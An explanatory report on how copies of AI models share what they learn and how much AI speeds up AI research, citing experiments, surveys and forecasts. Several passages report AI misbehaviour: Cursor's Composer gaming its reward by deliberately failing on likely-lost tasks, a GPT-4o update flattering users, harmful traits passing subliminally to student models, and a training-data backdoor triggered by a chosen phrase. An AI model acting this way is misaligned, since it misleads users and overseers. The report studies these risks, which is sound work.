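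Pooling helped most where data was scarce. In laboratories with small datasets, a network trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often on average than each laboratory's own method. The same network did no better than one trained only on local recordings in laboratories with plenty of data, apparently because it was too small to absorb all the pooled data. A much larger network did benefit from pooling in those laboratories.

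The most direct test of whether one robot's experience can help another had a Google robot attempt skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. The Google robot succeeded in 27% of attempts without the pooled data and 76% with it. When the researchers left the other robot's recordings out of the pool, success fell to 43%.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on a humanoid and on a different pair of arms, even though those tasks had been demonstrated only on a two-armed tabletop robot. But the model had trained on data from all three robots, so it had already learned how each one moved. A skill can therefore be copied instantly between identical robots, while a new type of robot would first need training on its own experience and might learn only part of the skill.

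### What a student keeps and loses

In an early test of distillation in 2015, Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on a test of 10,000. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained by itself but only 74 when trained on the large network's outputs. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

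The method also works for reasoning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics contest, not far below R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, it scored only 47%.

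However, student models can seem more capable than they are. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters were impressed at first because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. Targeted tests showed the models had gained little of its factual knowledge, except on the kinds of questions their training data covered well.

### Traits that pass without being taught

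A student model can also learn things that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers alone. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. When the teacher tended to give harmful answers, the student began to give some too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

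The trait passed reliably only if the teacher and student had the same starting point. To see why, suppose the delivery network also produces a meaningless code number by multiplying the distance by the same weight it uses to predict delivery times. A teacher with a weight of 3 gives a two-kilometre delivery the code 6. A student built in the same way can match that code only by moving its own weight to 3, so it also learns to predict delivery times, although its training data didn't include them. A student whose design reverses the sign of the code would have to move its weight to −3, which would make its predicted delivery times nonsensical.

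Researchers disagree about how far this applies to large language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. Outsiders can't test this explanation on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models where the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how it fine-tunes them. LoRA probably isn't the full explanation, since Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect without it in a small digit-recognition network. They also proved mathematically that the effect should occur for a single small training step when the models share a starting point.

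If the effect is general, it is a particular risk for copies of one model, since they share a starting point. Checking the lessons for bad content would not be enough to stop a fault from spreading. Covenant's checking program might not help either, because it tests whether a contribution improves predictions, and a contribution could do that and still carry an unwanted trait.

### Sharing notes instead of weights

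Agents can avoid the problems of merging weights by sharing text. Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays Minecraft and saves each skill it masters as a short program in a library. It completed all four new tasks it was given in a fresh world. Without the library, it took longer and sometimes failed. AutoGPT, an agent with a different design, had failed at all four tasks, but it completed some of them once the researchers gave it Voyager's library. It needed no training to use the skills, though it used them less well than Voyager did.

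Notes can also help on ordinary computer work. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues had agents extract reusable routines from tasks they had done on websites. These notes raised the success rate by 51% on one benchmark and 25% on another, relative to the same kind of agent without them.

Both experiments show that written experience is useful, but they provide little evidence about how many agents can usefully share it, because most of the gains came from agents that used their own notes. A better test would give a hundred agents the same tasks and budget twice, once with private notes and once with a shared collection. It should also count the computation used for reading, since a collection that grows with every agent soon becomes too long to read in full. The AIDE² agents had a similar problem with their own histories, and did better with a short summary.

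### When sharing is cheap, and what it buys

Copies can share what they have learned with little effort when they start from the same weights, run on machines that use those weights in the same way, and combine their changes regularly. Sharing becomes difficult when the copies have trained apart for a long time, have different designs or control different bodies. Developers then have to train a model on the pooled experience or accept that part of each skill will be lost.

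Sharing has diminishing returns even when it takes few resources. Douillard and colleagues varied the number of copies but trained each for the same length of time, so more copies meant more data and more compute.

| Copies | Data and compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 16.23 |
| 4 | 4× | 15.18 |
| 8 | 8× | 15.02 |
| 16 | 16× | 14.91 |
| 64 | 64× | 14.96 |

The first eight copies brought nearly all of the gain, and going from 16 to 64 brought none. A single copy that trained for eight times as long reached 14.72, a better result than the 64 copies achieved with eight times its data and compute. The 64 copies finished in an eighth of the time, which may matter more to a company that needs a model quickly. This was a small model, and larger ones lose less when the work is divided, so they may also benefit from more copies.

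## Whether deployed systems pool what they learn

In the experiments above, researchers arranged for copies to exchange what they had learned. Most language models in everyday use don't do this, because developers freeze the weights before release. If one copy spends an hour finding out why a customer's software keeps crashing, the answer exists only in its context, the text it can refer to during that session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that such lessons vanish when the conversation ends. Meanwhile, another copy may be spending an hour on the same fault for somebody else. Hinton's argument about copies that average their changes applies during training, but usually not after release.

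### How experience gets back to the other copies

Some lessons do reach the other copies later, and the delay ranges from hours to months.

| Route | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next version | Most chatbots | Weeks to months |
| Frequent updates from user feedback | Cursor's coding models | 1.5 to 5 hours |
| Training on users' own devices | Google's phone keyboard | 4 to 5 days of training |
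| Software updates for a fleet | Waymo's driverless cars | 9 to 32 days in one case |
| Stored notes | Coding agents | Ready for the next task |

Developers most commonly pool what deployed systems learn by training the next version on selected records of how people used the last one. Releases now come quickly. Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. But a model released a week after its predecessor may not have learned anything from that week's use. Some developers instead collect feedback before the main release, as Cognition did when it gave a small group of users an early version of its SWE-1.6 coding model.

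Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a much shorter feedback loop. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if not, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to show nothing when p is lower. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

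Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that writes and edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a five-hour cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs automatic tests before release. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and each update needs a very large batch of user reactions because they are a noisy signal. The model can learn what millions of programmers tend to like, but it probably wouldn't retain an obscure fix that one of them showed it.

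Google's phone keyboard uses federated averaging, so what people type stays on their phones. In 2018, Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google reported that a model for predicting the next word had learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones.

Vehicle fleets show both the strength and the weakness of shared updates. On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged the path of a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software, but the second had learned nothing from the first one's collision. Waymo's engineers wrote a fix, began installing it nine days after the collisions and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. Human drivers would have had to learn the lesson one by one. But people had to work out what had gone wrong with the cars, and updates don't always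 work. In late 2025, Waymo changed its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the city's school district reported at least five more violations afterwards.

Robots can also learn from pooled experience more directly. In 2021 and 2022, Google had 23 robots sort rubbish in its offices, and one system learned from the experience of all of them. It sorted about 84% of items correctly in tests based on what the robots had encountered in the offices. However, about 540,000 of the attempts it learned from took place in practice rooms and only about 32,500 in real use.

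Stored notes are the quickest way for deployed systems to share what they learn because they require no training. Coding agents already read files of instructions and lessons from earlier sessions, usually within one project or company. AIAIAI.FYI summarises a news report that OpenAI is building a platform, Athena, on which agents record rules about a company's data for other agents to reuse.

### Is learning on the job the missing piece?

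The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that one of the main limits on AI's usefulness is the lack of continual learning, which means learning from new experience without losing earlier abilities. Patel says employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make many small improvements. Someone who uses a frozen model can only rewrite its instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving written notes to the next student, who has never played. After spending more than a hundred hours trying to automate parts of the podcast's production, Patel still hired people to do them.

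Patel put even odds on AI being able to learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person does by 2032. In the same essay, Patel argued that once models can learn on the job, copies doing every kind of work could combine their lessons, and the result might soon amount to a superintelligence even without better algorithms. But Patel thinks models can't yet use most of this advantage in sharing knowledge.

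Nathan Lambert argued on Interconnects that continual learning doesn't matter for AI's current course, because larger models given the right context will become indistinguishable from a person who learns. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests this could work through long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. An employee may take six months to become useful, and a model might eventually hold a record of those six months in its context.

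Giving every copy of a model the full record of every other copy's work would take an impractical amount of memory, even with newer designs that use less. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Meta's Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token of context. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than one of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold. By comparison, training the same model stored only about 0.075 bits in its weights for each token it read. Dwarkesh Patel doesn't consider memory the main obstacle, however.

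The same essay describes on-policy self-distillation, a way to move lessons from the context into the weights. After a long session, the copy of the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher. The original model tries the same kind of work without that context, and training adjusts its weights until its predictions match the teacher's. The work doesn't need a separate score, and the model gets a correction at every word instead of a single one at the end. The method depends on the teacher having learned the right lessons.

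Opinion inside the companies is divided. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release partial versions within a year but might need another five to ten years to match people. He expected this gradual progress to prevent runaway gains for the company that advanced first.

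Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic so far, since frozen weights are still the norm. The strongest version of Patel's view has not held up well either, because frozen models improved greatly in 2026 and the Navier–Stokes agents did original mathematics largely by exchanging text. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge names unsolved continual learning as one thing that could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, but considers that outcome unlikely.

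### Tests of learning on the job

An agent that does well on its tenth task may have been good at that task from the start. To account for this, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each agent twice, once with its experience and once with its memory wiped before every problem. For example, an agent that scores 40 out of 100 with a wiped memory and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

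In one of the six tests, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The table shows the average gain over all six tests.

| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 25% | 20% |
| A history that a coding tool condenses | 24% | 15% |
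| Notes that it writes for itself | 18% | 8% |
| Memories that a program selects (Mem0) | Not reported | 20% |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | Not reported | 9% |

The full history did as well as any other method tested, although the margins of error are several points wide. But a full history is the hardest form of experience to share with a thousand other copies, and notes, which are easy to share, lost much of the benefit. The tests covered only tens of problems, and the full history of a year's work would not fit in the context.

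Some agents drew the wrong lessons from their experience. In the talk *Continual Learning Bench* (Snorkel AI, 2026), Parth Asawa describes an agent that forecast sales of bed frames. Its first forecast was too high and its second too low, so it went back to the first instead of trying a number in between. Other agents kept using their early conclusions about the database after feedback had shown those conclusions were wrong. If agents like these shared their notes, they would spread such mistakes too.

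*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of learning, because an agent that learned nothing between levels but had a 76% chance of passing each one it reached would pass about 47% of the levels and complete 25% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical score by 5.3 percentage points, but part of that gain may come from the second attempt alone.

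Models can also score poorly at work for reasons other than poor learning. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites results from simulated customer service at a bank, where leading models completed around 25% of tasks. The best models completed only about 40% even when their instructions already included the essential documents, so perfect notes from another copy would still leave most of those tasks undone.

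### Forgetting

If developers updated the weights, copies would not have to reread notes, but training on new data can damage what a network learned earlier. If the city copy of the delivery network trains on a month of country deliveries, its weight falls from 4 to 2, and its predictions for the city are then half what they should be. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since 1989. Developers can prevent much of it by mixing old examples with the new ones, if they still have the old examples and the network can tell the two situations apart.

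Factories can't always keep old training data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of data from the German manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product versions. Bosch's machines produce too much sensor data to store it all, and a model updated for a new version can get worse at predicting faults for versions still in production. Methods designed to limit this forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included simply training on the new data.

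Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company that aims to build a continually learning model with a trillion weights, which would be a proper test of that claim.

Lessons from different customers can also conflict, as when two companies have different rules for naming files. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and the start-up Engram, featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train each team's knowledge into a model's weights. Such models might learn a job much better, but their weights would diverge and become harder to merge.

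### Privacy, security and checks before release

Much of what a model could learn at work belongs to somebody else. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and in August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. A bank has little reason to share what its agents learn about fraud with its competitors' agents. Some organisations object even to a developer storing their data. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed its secret questions.

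Training on private text is risky because models can repeat it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data word for word. If a customer withdraws consent, a company can delete a stored note, but removing that customer's information from a model's weights is much harder.

A system that learns from all its users also learns from any attackers among them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a chosen phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. Gibberish does little harm, but if a system pooled its updates, any attacker who got past the filters could affect every user.

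Frequent updates also leave less time for checks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how developers now freeze a model, test it and leave it unchanged for months. If the weights change every day, the test results soon describe a model that is no longer in use. Slides for the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) add that existing safety tests cost too much to repeat continually. Cursor tests every version of Composer within its five-hour cycle, but mainly for worse coding performance, which a computer can check quickly.

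Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in August 2026 that daily updates are a reason not to write safety rules into law yet. They could equally be a reason to limit how much a model may change between full tests. Either way, a careful developer would release what its machines learn more slowly than the machines could share it.

### Shared faults and human institutions

Composer's users have already received some faults along with its improvements. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. Cursor noticed both behaviors and changed the rewards.

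In a better-known case, OpenAI included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the rewards for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI later said that the ratings had probably contributed. The update had done well in automatic tests and a trial with users, although some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it.

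Identical copies are also poor at checking one another. If three human reviewers each independently miss 10% of errors, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. Three identical copies could all miss the same 10%. Real reviewers share some of their training, so the actual difference is smaller. Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, two language models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

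A shared fault can also overload the people who handle exceptions. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests came in at once that some cars waited too long for a reply and blocked traffic. Human drivers also make mistakes at dead traffic lights, but they don't all depend on the same support team.

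Comparing one teacher with a million machines leaves out advantages people have in accumulating knowledge. A nurse who learns something in the morning can use it in the afternoon, and institutions can spread a good lesson to people who never meet. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that a 19-item checklist had reduced deaths after surgery from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world. Anybody could copy the checklist, though each hospital's staff had to learn to use it. Schools and professional bodies also preserve knowledge after the people who discovered it have gone.

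These institutions can be very slow. A 2011 review by Zoë Slote Morris and colleagues found that several studies put the average delay between medical research and its use in practice at 17 years, although they measured different things. Even a model updated only every few months is far quicker, but that speed matters less when a lesson is private, local or still in doubt.

A company can limit the harm from shared faults by sending an update to a few machines first. The security company CrowdStrike didn't do this in July 2024, and a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers even though CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. The company now releases such updates in stages, so most customers wait longer for each one.

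## Staff surveys and expert forecasts

Even if copies of a model share little of what they learn at work, they could still speed up AI research by making researchers more productive. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

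This ratio is called uplift, a word with several meanings. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, prefers a strict one. In this sense, a fourfold uplift means that AI is worth as much to the company as having its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A second meaning compares AI to having four times as many employees, which would be worth less because people working in parallel duplicate effort. A third is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. This tends to give the largest number, because without AI people would have chosen other tasks. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that Anthropic's uplift in the strict sense is 1.55.

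Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below four. In February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Comments on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's essay quote this remark alongside a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model at the time. The median answer was that AI had doubled their productivity, and answers ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. Amodei and the staff could both be right, because he was describing the company's overall pace and they were describing their own work.

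### Value and speed

METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have delivered without AI. The medians for these three questions were between 1.4 and 2. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3.

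The gap arises because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9-fold, although the website may be worth very little.

Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The rise may be more reliable than the levels, since someone who always overstates by 50% will still report the right proportional change. But METR collected all three answers at once, so the rise is based on what people remember and expect. Surveying the same people again would provide better evidence.

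Another reason for caution is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a ten-fold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier experiment in which developers had misjudged how AI affected their work.

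### The developers who were slower with AI

That experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

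The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about those of 2026. The developers' misjudgement matters more for interpreting later surveys, but nobody knows how to correct for it. Subtracting the same 40 percentage points from Anthropic's four-fold gain would leave 3.6-fold, while reducing it by the same proportion would leave a little under three-fold.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours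 with AI but 20 without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but does nothing for the rest. AI saves five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer keeps those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers now often run several agents at once, or do something else while an agent works, so it's no longer clear how many hours to record for a task. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Shorter trials with higher pay might work, and so might trials in which METR sets the tasks.

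METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also estimates savings from records of people working with coding agents. It puts the time saved by seven METR staff at between 1.5-fold and 13-fold on the tasks where they used Claude Code. This is a soft upper limit on the real gain because, as Epoch AI explains about a similar estimate, engineers without AI would have built less or built something different instead of reproducing the same output by hand.

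### What eight times the code implies

Another approach starts from what people produce. Anthropic's staff were merging about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, worked out what this implies about uplift if researchers divide their time sensibly. In the simplest version,

uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

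If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half of the job, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8.

One might expect the answer to depend on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking or talking to colleagues. Kwa found that it hardly does:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
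|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers will move their time away from coding, so AI must be speeding up coding enormously for code output to have risen eight-fold. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The differences in coding time and in speed-up per hour almost cancel.

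The result is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. With 30%, the same formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3.

The new code may also be less valuable per line. Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code. AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines with AI, though the margin of error was wide. Dividing eight by 1.8 and again allowing for low-stakes code lowers the uplift to about two. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

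Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Its weakest assumption is that researchers write extra code only when that is the best use of their time. They may also write it because it has become easy and enjoyable, in which case the eight-fold increase would be much weaker evidence about research.

### From busier staff to faster research

An uplift of four speeds up research by less than a factor of four, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt uses the Cobb-Douglas formula from the growth models, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If compute stays the same, a four-fold gain in labour multiplies research progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Greenblatt considers labour exponents as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give multipliers of about 1.5 and 2.6.

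| Uplift for staff | Basis | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Highest value median in METR's survey | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | Anthropic's poll | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because some of it comes from bigger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to training compute. With that split, a four-fold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3-fold.

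Anthropic, by contrast, has estimated that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observes. With Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, that implies an exponent of about 0.25 on labour, just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. If "productivity" in its poll meant something looser than strict uplift, the two estimates may not conflict.

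More chips can matter as much as more productive staff. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by the same formula multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. That is about as much as an uplift of 2.5 contributes, and the gain repeats each year that compute keeps tripling.

A lower uplift would also weaken the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength at about 0.6, assuming the four-fold figure. That estimate falls to about 0.4 with an uplift of 2.5 and about 0.2 with an uplift of 1.55. A loop that weak could still be strengthening, but it would have further to go than the staff poll suggests.

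### Asking staff to rule something out

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to judge whether a model might be dangerous. It asked 16 staff members whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic treated their answers as a main piece of evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* heavily criticises Anthropic's staff survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so staff who put the chance at 40% and staff who put it at zero would have given the same answer. In the introduction, Anthropic told staff that the survey would help rule the danger in or out, and the crucial table referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave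 a higher answer, but nobody who gave the lowest, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but it relied mainly on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report of such automation after months of public use. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing anybody, which a question about replacement would miss. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and answers in percentages. In its own survey, METR also suggested asking managers, who have to decide what AI tools are worth to a team.

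The answers had started to change by the time of Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 Anthropic researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. But Todd argues that the uplift from earlier models was probably too small to explain how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessors.

### Forecasts of a faster pace

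Forecasters have to judge both how capable AI will become and how much that will speed up research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

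This is a very high bar. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year over those six years, as in the earlier example of dividing credit between hardware and algorithms, it would have to grow about 3,400-fold a year to achieve the same growth in two years. If training compute still grew five-fold a year, algorithms would have to become almost 700 times as efficient each year.

No published evidence shows growth like that. The two- to three-fold speed-up that Epoch AI found with reasoning models might come close to the threshold if ability scores track effective compute. But it began in 2024, so the forecasters could already have taken it into account. People may still dispute the answer in 2029, because the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two very different models are equally good.

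In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a chance of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. Clark defined this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. Clark put the chance at 30% for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026. The same week, Clark told Axios it was "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 there would be a system that you could tell to make a better version of itself and that would then do so entirely on its own. The first definition is easier to meet because it only requires that a system could plausibly do this, so people could easily disagree about whether the forecast came true.

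Clark's main reason for not expecting it sooner was that AI had not yet shown the kind of creativity that changes a field. Four months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which weakens that reason, but Clark had warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. Clark works for a company that benefits if people believe the forecast, although the argument relies mostly on public benchmarks that anyone can check. Clark also said that if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have some fundamental deficiency.

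### How forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger panel of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of whether and when more than half of its members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. The system would have to be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

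Clark's 2028 and the panel's 2050 could both be right, since a model might be able to train its successor long before it could outdo the best lawyers and accountants. But 22 years is a long gap if, as many people expect, automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. The panel's question is also awkward because respondents have to predict what the panel will think. Readers found an error in how the institute had presented an earlier question of this type, and according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report.

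Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be compared with events.

| Forecast | Date of survey | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
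| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | 60% | September 2026 |

The first result may be less bad for the experts than it looks. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the benchmark had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% means five correct answers. Still, the median expert had not expected that score until 2030. The third forecast, from the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), was not wrong, because events with a 60% chance often happen. But the event happened in the first year of a period of about 15 years.

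The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on three other benchmarks. These errors suggest that forecasts of AI's abilities are usually too cautious. They are weaker evidence that the 20% and 8% in METR's pilot should be higher, because forecasters can underestimate how well AI does on a test and still be right about how little that speeds up research.

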